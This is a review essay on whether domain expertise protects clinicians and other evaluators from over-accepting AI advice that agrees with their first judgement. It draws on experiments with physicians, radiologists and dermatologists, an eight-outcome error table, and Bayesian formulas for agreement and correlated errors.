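# Does domain expertise protect against AI advice that confirms what the evaluator already believes?

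## What the question asks and how acceptance is measured

People tend to accept an AI system's advice more readily, and check it less, when it matches what they already think. Most of the research comes from medicine, where a physician reads a scan or a patient's history, a program analyzes the same material, and the physician then decides. Fewer studies cover psychologists, police officers, teachers and people who evaluate language models. Researchers still disagree about whether knowing the subject well weakens this tendency, strengthens it or has no effect on it.

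A small study of ear infections shows this tendency clearly. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked eleven physicians to diagnose ten children who might have recurrent middle ear infections. Each physician made a diagnosis alone, then saw an AI system's diagnosis, then saw it again with an explanation. Rosenbacke had set the system to be wrong in 40% of cases without telling the physicians. In 48 of the assisted decisions, the physician had already made a wrong diagnosis and the AI gave the same one. A physician questioned it only once. One participant, who took the AI's agreement to mean that a diagnosis was right, said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." Another said that a matching answer from the AI perhaps made the diagnosis more accurate, whereas a "no" would be a reason to look at more information.

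The ethicists Kempt and Nagel would turn this habit into a rule. They propose that a physician seek another human opinion only when the AI's diagnosis differs substantially from the physician's own. *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, criticises this proposal.

The same problem arises in the oversight of AI. Developers and hospitals have specialists judge model outputs because they expect specialists to catch errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, for example, three radiologists scored a language model's reasoning about mistakes in radiology reports, giving it 4.57 out of 5 on average. If a specialist gives a wrong output a high score because it matches what she already believed, her score counts as evidence that the output was right.

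### Terms

A person's *first judgement* is the answer they give, or would give, before seeing the AI's advice. Advice is *congenial* if it agrees with that judgement or with a belief the person already holds, and *contradicting* if it disagrees. *Prior-congruent acceptance* means accepting advice more readily, or checking it less, because it is congenial.

The same behaviour occurs without AI. In one experiment in *More than true or false* (2026), people judged whether claims about socioscientific topics were valid. They accepted 47% of the false claims that fitted their prior beliefs and 31% of the false claims that went against them. For true claims, the figures were 80% and 62%. Fitting a prior belief therefore raised acceptance by about the same amount for true and false claims. People told true from false about equally well whether or not the claims fitted their beliefs, but they applied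 a lower standard to the claims that did. The lower standard helps when such a claim is true, which is one reason people find it hard to notice that they are applying it.

The term "prior-congruent acceptance" describes a behaviour without specifying its cause. The behaviour may be sensible, since two sources that reach the same answer independently can deserve more trust than one. Two biases are also common explanations in the literature. *Confirmation bias* is the habit of seeking, weighing or recalling evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Automation bias* is following a machine's output without enough checking, whether or not it fits one's own view.

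When the advice is congenial, both biases lead to the same result: the person accepts it and moves on. A shared wrong diagnosis therefore can't reveal which of them was at work. They come apart when the advice contradicts the person. Automation bias predicts that the person will drop their own answer and take the machine's. Confirmation bias predicts that they will find something wrong with the machine and stay put. (Some medical writers define automation bias in a way that covers only this situation. In *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, for instance, it is the tendency to favour a machine's diagnosis over a physician's expertise.)

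Rosenbacke's interviews contain both reactions. A physician who had seen few children with ear infections preferred following the algorithm to "making wild guesses". Another refused to change their assessment because the AI put a lot of weight on heredity and the physician did not. Rosenbacke classifies that refusal as commitment bias, sticking to a decision because one has already made it, though from the outside it looks just like confirmation bias. He also doubts that confirmation bias in the strict sense explains what happened when physician and AI agreed, because the physicians passively accepted the match and stopped looking, without twisting any evidence.

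### The usual experiment

In most studies, a participant judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement. The researchers know the correct answer and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. An experiment with only correct advice would miss any harm that wrong advice causes. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier work in which physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice from a computer, but fell far below their unaided accuracy when the advice was wrong.

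*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* is a simple example of the design. General practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI output. In everyday cases, where the output was correct, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. Where the output was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, yet the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. Measuring confidence is useful because advice can affect a person whose answer stays the same. For example, a physician who keeps a wrong diagnosis but feels surer of it has less reason to order another test.

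Without the first step, it is impossible to tell what kind of mistake someone has made. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists working with an AI model missed a diagnosis in 35 of 920 readings, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those 35. The 19 came from only six cases, and in four of the six, pathologists had found the carcinoma when they read the slides unaided. At least some of the shared errors were therefore correct readings that someone abandoned when working with the AI, rather than cancers they had never seen.

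The time between the two judgements also matters. If the final judgement comes straight after the first, people may stick to an answer only because they have just committed to it. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had clinicians read the same images in separate phases at least two weeks apart. A gap like this weakens this commitment, but people who read the same image twice do not always agree with themselves, so some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the advice.

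### Eight outcomes

When a task has only two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole, there are eight possible outcomes, because the first judgement is right or wrong, the advice is right or wrong, and the person keeps the first answer or switches. Four of these outcomes end in a wrong answer. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024) named three of these errors in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, a comment on the melanoma study. In their reply, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) added the fourth error and the four outcomes in which the final answer is correct.

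| First judgement | AI advice | The person | Outcome | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | keeps | Correct true confirmation | |
| Right | Right | switches | **True confirmation error** | Doctor and AI both recognise a melanoma; the doctor then decides it is a harmless mole. |
| Right | Wrong | keeps | Correct false conflict | |
| Right | Wrong | switches | **False conflict error** | The doctor recognises a melanoma, the AI's answer is "mole", and the doctor changes to "mole". |
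| Wrong | Right | switches | Correct true conflict | |
| Wrong | Right | keeps | **True conflict error** | The doctor takes a melanoma for a mole, the AI's answer is "melanoma", and the doctor stays with "mole". |
| Wrong | Wrong | switches | Correct false confirmation | |
| Wrong | Wrong | keeps | **False confirmation error** | Doctor and AI both take a melanoma for a mole, and the doctor leaves it at that. |

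"Confirmation" means that the advice agrees with the evaluator's first judgement, and "conflict" means that it disagrees. "True" and "false" describe whether the advice is correct, so a false confirmation is incorrect advice that agrees with that judgement.

True confirmation errors seem strange because the person abandons a correct answer that the AI has just supported. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations from the AI may have put clinicians off. The readings were two weeks apart, so ordinary inconsistency could also produce these errors.

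The scheme works for yes-or-no tasks but less well for others. With three or more possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, and the table has no row for that. In the pathology study, one head and neck specialist rejected the AI's suggestion of low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal tissue) and chose high-grade dysplasia, but the slide showed carcinoma. The specialist's answer was wrong but less dangerous than the AI's, a difference that a table of right and wrong answers would not record.

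### What "protect" could mean

"Does expertise protect?" is too vague to test. It breaks up into three questions, each about a different set of cases:

- **Do experts catch more wrong advice when it contradicts them?** Take the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. The measure is the share in which the person switches, a false conflict error.
- **Do experts reject more correct advice when it contradicts them?** Take the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. The measure is the share in which the person refuses to switch, a true conflict error.
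- **Do experts accept more wrong advice when it agrees with them?** Take the cases where both were wrong. The measure is the share in which the person keeps the answer, a false confirmation error.

An expert can resist bad AI advice that contradicts her judgment and still accept bad advice that confirms it. A physician who never changes her mind makes no false conflict errors but every possible true conflict error. A colleague who always copies the AI has the opposite record. Yet both make every possible false confirmation error, because when physician and AI agree, keeping one's own answer and copying the AI's lead to the same result. Only someone who re-examines the case for a reason of their own will avoid this error. An expert's resistance to bad advice when she and the AI disagree is therefore weak evidence of how she behaves when they agree.

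People rarely revise a first judgement unprompted, so a high share of kept answers does not prove that the AI's agreement had any effect. A physician who ignored the AI entirely would also keep every wrong diagnosis it happened to share. To isolate the effect of agreement, a researcher needs a comparison, such as a group that takes a second look without advice, or a record of how long people spend checking confirming and contradicting advice. Rosenbacke's ear-infection study had no group that took a second look without advice. Its physicians almost never revised the 48 errors they shared with the AI, which fits prior-congruent acceptance, and the interviews make that reading more plausible (one physician called the AI's support "reassuring"). But the numbers would be much the same if the physicians had paid no attention to the AI.

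### Rates and counts

An error *rate* is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in which that error was possible. An error *count* here means the number of errors per hundred cases, including cases in which that error was not possible. The two measures can support opposite conclusions about expertise.

Suppose a specialist misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100 and a novice misdiagnoses 40. The AI makes the same mistake on 2 of the specialist's 10 and 8 of the novice's 40, and neither of them ever questions an AI that agrees. The specialist then makes 2 false confirmation errors per 100 patients and the novice makes 8, so the specialist looks four times safer. But both accept 100% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI confirms. Training has given the specialist fewer wrong answers to confirm but hasn't changed how she treats confirmation. If the novice reconsidered and corrected two of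 his eight errors, his rate would drop to 75%. The specialist would then be the more credulous of the two, but her patients would still be better off, with 2 of these errors per 100 compared with his 6.

A hospital deciding who should use the software should care about the number of errors. Anyone asking whether expertise changes how people respond to agreement needs the error rate, and the correct outcomes in the table are part of its denominator. Wies and colleagues made this point about the melanoma data, which contained 160 true conflict errors. These were 10.6% of all decisions but 44.6% of the cases where that error could occur.

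Published figures sometimes mix up counts and rates. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues call their measure a false confirmation "rate", but they divide by all clinical decisions, which makes it a count. Their 22% for the ear-infection study is therefore a count, and it depends heavily on Rosenbacke's choice to make the AI wrong so often. The rate in that study was close to 100%. Rates also have a weakness, because very accurate experts seldom make the same mistake as the AI, so their false confirmation rate may be based on only a handful of cases.

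### Who counts as an expert

*Domain expertise* here means knowledge and skill in the subject being judged. Researchers measure it in four main ways, which do not always identify the same people as experts.

Credentials are the easiest measure of expertise to collect. The pathology study distinguished head and neck specialists from other pathologists, and noted who had only recently passed their board examinations. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, compared lung-cancer experts with other physicians when both used an AI tool to predict how patients would fare on immunotherapy, and sorted their decisions into the same eight outcomes.

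Other researchers measure expertise by years of practice or career stage. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, medical students, junior and intermediate trainees, and experts marked out the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. Before any AI help, the experts missed less of the sella than the students (an average error of 18.1% against 28.2%), but intermediate trainees missed about as little as the experts. The experts also wrongly included slightly more surrounding tissue than the students (24.0% against 22.4%). Seniority was therefore only a rough guide to how much of the sella participants missed, and no guide to how much surrounding tissue they wrongly included.

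Defining experts by their tested accuracy avoids that problem. Wies and colleagues counted clinicians as top performers if they reached the AI's accuracy of 80.4%, and took the bottom quarter as the weakest. They concede that a clinic cannot easily tell how well its physicians perform relative to one another, although years of experience or the number of lesions seen each week may be a clue. Sorting by score also means that some people reach the top group partly by luck, and they will tend to score lower the next time whether or not an AI is involved.

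The last method, asking people how expert they are, measures *perceived expertise*, which may predict behaviour better than it predicts accuracy. One of Rosenbacke's physicians found it "hard to believe the algorithm knows more than I do". Someone with that attitude would tend to reject contradicting advice whether or not it was correct. A researcher who groups participants by self-rating may be comparing confident people with hesitant ones, and the result might not hold for people with demonstrated skill at the task.

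## When agreement is a good reason to trust advice

When an evaluator and an AI independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is a reason to trust it more, so favoring advice that confirms a prior belief is not always a bias. How much more trust is justified depends on how accurate each of them is and whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. The person's first judgement is right with probability *h*, and the AI is right with probability *a*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong than on any others.

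With only two possible answers, person and AI agree when both are right, which has probability *ha*, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). The chance that their common answer is correct is therefore:

P(correct | agree) = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*))

They disagree when exactly one of them is right. That is the AI with probability (1 − *h*)*a* and the person with probability *h*(1 − *a*), so:

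P(AI right | disagree) = (1 − *h*)*a* / ((1 − *h*)*a* + *h*(1 − *a*))

The table applies these formulas to an expert who is right 90% of the time and a novice who is right 60% of the time. In the last column, the expert has a better AI.

| Per 100 cases | Expert, AI 80% accurate | Novice, AI 80% accurate | Expert, AI 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 48 | 85.5 |
| Only the person right | 18 | 12 | 4.5 |
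| Only the AI right | 8 | 32 | 9.5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chance the answer is correct when they agree | 97% | 86% | 99% |
| Chance the AI is right when they disagree | 31% | 73% | 68% |

With the 80% AI, both people should feel surer when it agrees with them. The expert's confidence should rise from 90% to 97% and the novice's from 60% to 86%. When the AI disagrees, the expert should keep her answer because the AI is right in only 31% of those cases, but the novice should switch because it is right in 73% of its disagreements with him. The second formula exceeds one half exactly when *a* is greater than *h*, so in a disagreement each person should go with whichever of the two is more accurate.

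An expert who follows this rule will look stubborn, because she accepts the AI's advice when it agrees with her and overrules it when it doesn't, as someone with a strong confirmation bias would. She is right to do so, but the same habit becomes a mistake if the hospital installs a better program. When she disagrees with an AI that is right 95% of the time, she is wrong in 68% of cases. If she always keeps her own answer, her accuracy stays at 90%, whereas switching to the AI's answer would raise it to 95%.

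By the same formulas, when the 80%-accurate AI agrees with the expert, about 1 answer in 37 is wrong, compared with 1 in 7 when it agrees with the novice. The novice therefore has much more reason to check advice that confirms his view, so an expert who checks such advice less than a novice does is not necessarily more biased.

In practice, an expert's accuracy varies from case to case. A specialist may be right 99% of the time on textbook moles and 60% on odd ones, and with the odd ones she should respond to the AI as the novice does. The formulas also don't distinguish agreement on "yes" from agreement on "no". Suppose that only 1 mole in 100 is a melanoma, and that the expert is still right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, both on melanomas and on harmless moles. When they agree, they are still right 97% of the time overall. But when they agree that a mole is a melanoma, they are right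 only about 27% of the time, because the harmless moles that both misread outnumber the melanomas that both catch. With more than two possible answers, agreement is usually stronger evidence, since two people who are both wrong will often give different answers.

### When person and AI make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail is that the expert and the AI make errors independently. A blurred image can mislead both a radiologist and a program, and the shared errors in the pathology study came from only a few cases.

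Suppose the expert is still right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, but both are wrong on 8% of cases instead of 2%. Both are then right on 78% of cases and they agree on 86%, so their shared answer is correct 91% of the time (78 divided by 86). The expert was already right 90% of the time without advice, so the AI's agreement barely raises the chance that she is right. If the AI made all of her mistakes as well as some of its own, their shared answer would be correct 89% of the time, and agreement would slightly lower that chance.

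Shared errors also undermine Kempt and Nagel's rule of asking a colleague only when the AI disagrees. The expert makes 10 mistakes per 100 cases. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, it disagrees with 8 of those mistakes, and a colleague reviews them. If the AI shares her errors, it disagrees with only 2. The other 8 go unreviewed, and they enter a training set if her answers are used as labels for a model.

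The expert starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her answer. Agreement from an independent AI with 80% accuracy multiplies those odds by four, because such an AI is four times as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. That gives 36 to 1, or 97%. In the shared-error example, the AI agrees with her on 87% of the cases she gets right and 80% of those she gets wrong, so its agreement should multiply her odds by only 1.08. If she overlooks the shared errors, she will multiply by four and feel 97% sure when she should be 91% sure. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

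Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modeled how correlation neglect affects decisions. In their model, AI advice helps by adding to the information a person already has, but it does harm overall when the errors from using it badly outweigh that benefit. If the person and the AI draw on mostly different evidence, even someone who ignores the overlap gains from the advice. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without it, and only a considerably stronger AI makes up for the double counting. At high overlap, it is always better to leave the decision either to the person alone or to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues also show that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided that it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. For example, a better program reading the same X-ray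 would make fewer mistakes, but the radiologist would already have used much of its evidence. These results are theoretical and assume that people ignore the overlap completely.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that specialists ignore the overlap between their own errors and an AI's. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. Among patients whom the panel considered free of a condition, radiologists who had not seen the AI's estimates still gave higher probabilities where the AI's were higher. Their errors therefore overlapped with the AI's even without its advice.

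The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates helped when radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a condition was absent. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues found best fitted these responses, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent. The first error cannot by itself make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, only not far enough, but the second error can. When the AI agrees with a radiologist, the first error makes the radiologist less confident than the evidence warrants and the second makes them more confident, so they may end up either too confident or not confident enough.

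Shared errors can also distort a person's view of how good the AI is. Physicians often learn late or never whether a diagnosis was right, and meanwhile they may judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied this strategy by asking people which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots and then giving them the opinions of virtual advisers. Participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback when the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own, but they misplaced their trust when the errors were correlated.

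Pescetelli and Yeung give the expected rate of agreement as *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), the denominator of the first formula above. This is 74% for the expert and her 80% AI. In the shared-error example, they agree 86% of the time. An expert who used the agreement rate as an estimate of the AI's accuracy would therefore slightly underrate an AI whose mistakes differed from hers and overrate an equally accurate one that repeated them.

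### A simulation in which some physicians never saw the AI

To find out how many errors physicians and the AI share, researchers need to know what physicians do when the AI's answer is hidden from them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) recorded this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a diagnostic assistant displayed its suggestions during the conversation. In the other 120, it ran with its suggestions hidden from the physician.

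When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis was the same wrong one in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where physicians could see the suggestion and in 19 of the 47 (40%) where they could not. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8, P = .09). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one.

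If physicians would have made the same mistake 40% of the time without the AI display, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened anyway, and the display accounts for about 8. This estimate is very rough because the interval is wide. Without the hidden condition, readers could easily have blamed the AI for all 29 errors.

The physicians and the assistant probably shared so many errors partly because the assistant was not an independent source. It worked only from the live conversation between the physician and the simulated patient, who answered only what the physician asked. If the physician never asked about a symptom, the assistant could not consider it. This was true in both conditions, although the visible version also suggested questions, which could have filled some of the gaps. The difficulty of the cases may also have contributed, since misleading symptoms can lead the physician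 and the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis. The study cannot separate these causes.

Agreement was still some evidence that a diagnosis was correct. In the hidden condition, the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion in 66 consultations and was correct in 47 of them (71%), compared with 51% of all first diagnoses in that condition. In the visible condition, the two matched in 102 consultations and were correct in 73 (72%). Displaying the suggestions made agreement more common, but a match was about as likely to be correct in either condition.

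The experiment has a gap that matters here. The suggestions were on screen throughout, so there was no separate first judgement, and nobody can sort the 29 errors into false confirmation errors and false conflict errors. (Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is also one of the authors' listed affiliations.)

### How people respond to agreement

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited more than 1,100 online participants for tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Participants marked their answer on a slider running from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, saw some advice, and could then move the slider. The researchers describe what happened with an activation-integration model. In the activation stage, a person decides whether to respond to the advice at all, which they counted as moving the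 slider by at least 3.5% of its width. In the integration stage, the person decides how far to move. A common measure of that distance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully.

Other things being equal, the odds that participants moved the slider were about a fifth as high when the advice agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some of that gap is an artefact, because participants already at the end of the slider couldn't move any further in that direction. Agreement also tended to make people surer of their first answer. This matches the formulas, at least in direction, since agreement should raise confidence and gives no reason to switch answers.

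A related paper, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), trained a neural network to predict activation. The network's predictions were highest for advice that was confident and wrong. A likely reason is that when people are usually right, the advice that contradicts them is mostly wrong, and they pay attention to contradiction.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested the model on 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a real AI system, though the researchers presented it as human advice in half the experiment. The dermatologists moved the slider in about 30% of cases, compared with 34% to 55% for laypeople given AI advice on the other tasks. They were again less likely to move it when the advice agreed with them, though the effect was weaker, with odds a little over half of those when it disagreed.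 More experienced dermatologists were less likely to move the slider, but experience made no clear difference to how far they moved it when they did.

The experienced dermatologists may not have been right to hold back. As a group, the dermatologists who received advice labelled as AI were right 67.6% of the time alone and 74.0% with advice, while the AI was right 83.3% of the time. If errors were independent, the AI would have been right in about 70% of disagreements, so the average participant should have deferred to it more. An experienced dermatologist would have been justified in overruling it only if she was considerably more accurate than her colleagues, and years in practice don't guarantee that. The statistical model also has a single coefficient for experience across all cases, so it shows that experience was associated with less response to advice in general, but not whether experienced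 dermatologists responded differently to advice that confirmed what they already believed.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how AI advice changes people's confidence. (DGP means "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) They showed 377 American adults 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21, before and after an AI recommended "more likely over" or "more likely under". Participants who were already nearly certain barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but changed them a lot when it disagreed. When participants had put the chance of "over" at 90% or more, their average estimate fell from 97.6% to 77.6% after the AI recommended "under".

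Confirmation had little effect even on people who could have become more confident. Once someone thought "over" was at least 62% likely, an "over" recommendation produced no detectable change on average. Given this AI's accuracy, a person at 70% should have risen to about 87% if their errors and the AI's were independent. The results show no sign that agreement inflated anyone's confidence. But many participants were already overconfident. They often reported near certainty on a task where their first answers were right only 61.8% of the time, and agreement left that confidence unchanged.

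In Kovach and colleagues' study, the AI was right 76.3% of the time and more accurate than the first judgements of more than 98% of participants, so nearly all of them would have done better to copy it. Participants who saw its advice were right only 66.2% of the time, and most of the lost accuracy came from cases where they and the AI disagreed. The researchers had told half the participants that the AI was about 76% accurate and better than most people, but this group did no better than the rest. More and less able participants changed their beliefs in similar ways. The task required no specialist knowledge, though, so these results are weak evidence about experts.

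### What would show a bias

Researchers often measure reliance by how often people take the AI's answer when it contradicts their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) improves on this measure by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, and also with one who follows the AI as often as they do but in the most suitable cases. These comparisons distinguish following the AI too much or too little from following it in the wrong cases. But this definition of reliance covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, so it leaves out advice that confirms what the person already believes.

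When advice confirms what a person already believes, one sign of bias would be more confidence than the formula warrants after accounting for the AI's real accuracy and the errors it shares with the person. For example, the expert may feel 97% sure when she should feel 91% sure. What she could have known also matters. In Rosenbacke's ear-infection study, the AI was right only 60% of the time, so even independent agreement should have multiplied a physician's odds by 1.5 rather than four. Physicians who found its support reassuring probably trusted it too much, but nobody had told them how often it was wrong.

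The other sign would be that the expert checks less than the risk of error justifies. She might spend ten times as long on cases where the 80%-accurate AI disagrees with her as on cases where it agrees. If their errors are independent, she is wrong in 31% of the disagreements and 3% of the agreements, so her time is well spent. If they share errors as in the earlier example, she is wrong in 14% of the disagreements and 9% of the agreements. The tenfold difference is then hard to defend, because 8 of her 10 mistakes are in the cases she checks less.

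## Physicians given wrong advice

In several experiments, physicians with different amounts of training received the same mixture of correct and wrong advice. The better-trained physicians usually accepted less of the wrong advice, which is the best evidence that domain expertise protects. But most of these experiments did not record the physicians' judgements before the advice, so they measure resistance to wrong advice in general and can't show whether the advice confirmed or contradicted what a physician already thought.

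### Chest X-rays

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest experiments, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis with supporting findings. Six of the suggestions were correct and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all of them, but some physicians read that the advice came from an AI model, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

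Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. Specialists' stated opinions of an AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

Whether the advice was correct mattered far more. Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians with both correct and wrong advice. Their accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians' was 38 points lower. Comparing only those differences would misleadingly suggest that expertise gave no protection. Gaube and colleagues also counted the physicians who accepted both of the wrong diagnoses they saw and those who rejected both. Because every physician saw exactly two, those counts show how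 much of the wrong advice each group accepted. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% of physicians | 42% of physicians |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% of physicians | 17% of physicians |
| Wrong advice accepted | about 50% | about 62% |
| Correct advice accepted | about 90% | about 75% |

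The radiologists accepted less of the wrong advice and more of the correct advice than the other physicians did, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier. Their ratings also fit this explanation, since radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

Still, accepting half of the wrong diagnoses is a lot for specialists, and their true error rate may be somewhat higher, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead. Some physicians who did well overall also followed both wrong diagnoses, and nothing the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitudes to AI, predicted who would do so. Physicians were much more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice on X-rays where the problem lay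 in a spot readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have anchored the physicians, who then looked for features of the X-ray that fitted it. That would be a form of confirmation bias, but the physicians would have been confirming a belief they got from the advice, which they saw before they could form their own view.

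*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up with the same X-rays, in which 223 physicians received only correct advice. In some cases, arrows on the image marked the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = .042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, but they had little room to improve. When the advice had arrows and was labeled as coming from an AI, internal and emergency physicians were right 86.8% of the time, nearly as often as radiologists whose advice had no arrows and was labeled as coming from a human (88.0%).

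The radiologists' dislike of AI advice did not reappear. Advice without arrows received an average rating of 5.28 out of 7 when labelled as AI, up from 4.96 in the earlier experiment, while its rating when labelled as human hardly changed. One explanation is that the two wrong diagnoses in the earlier experiment damaged the AI's reputation but not Dr. Johnson's.

Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, although they were not significantly more accurate. The label made almost no difference to the other physicians' confidence. Gaube and colleagues suggest that specialists may think an AI examines an image differently from a person, and so treat its agreement as stronger evidence. That would justify more confidence only if the AI did not make the same mistakes as the specialists. The study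 included no wrong advice and did not ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the advice, so it can't establish whether the AI made the same mistakes or whether its agreement caused the extra confidence. The results do raise the possibility that specialists resist wrong advice better than other physicians but are more reassured when an AI agrees with them.

### Mammograms

Experience made a larger difference in Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

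When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were about equally accurate, at 80% to 82%. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. Testing these radiologists only with correct suggestions would have shown little difference between experience levels.

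Most of the protection appeared only in the most experienced group, and even those radiologists chose the wrong category more often than the right one. Moderately experienced radiologists did just five points better than beginners. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five members, too few to show how much a long career helps.

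*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment was also limited by not using a real AI. It measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new product, which may differ from how they use software they have worked with for months. Wrong suggestions also made up 30% of the main set. A hospital's software would probably be wrong less often, so its users would have fewer opportunities to learn that they should check it.

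AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a later experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of them never examined the relevant part of the image closely enough to disagree with the AI, rather than weighing the evidence and then deferring to it.

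### General practitioners and skin lesions

Unlike the X-ray and mammography experiments, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* recorded first judgements. The fictitious AI output was wrong for two of the ten skin lesions, presenting a harmless lesion as malignant and a malignant one as harmless. The 50 general practitioners made 100 diagnoses of these two lesions, so the 24-point fall was from 46 correct answers to 22. They therefore abandoned at least 24 of the 46 correct answers, a false conflict error rate of at least 52%. Correct decisions about what to do for the patient fell from 54% to 25%.

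Only five of the doctors (10%) counted as "resilient" to the wrong diagnoses, on a score the researchers based on answers before and after the advice. These doctors were more likely to regularly use a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier for examining skin (p = .005), and were somewhat more confident in dermatology (p = .049). Age, sex and training were only weakly associated with resilience. The resilient doctors did about as well as the others when the AI was correct, so there was no sign that their independence led them to reject good advice.

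Regularly using a dermatoscope, a specialist's instrument, is probably a better sign of skill than attending a course. But the comparison is fragile because it includes only five resilient doctors, and 70% of the sample had not used a dermatoscope in the previous year. Confidence and skill are also hard to separate, because doctors who examine more skin are likely to have more of both.

The other 54 first answers were already wrong. Some of them presumably matched the AI's wrong answer, especially for the harmless lesion, which only 32% of the doctors had diagnosed correctly alone. A false confirmation error was possible only in these cases. The pilot does not report them separately, so its finding about dermatoscope users applies to wrong advice as a whole.

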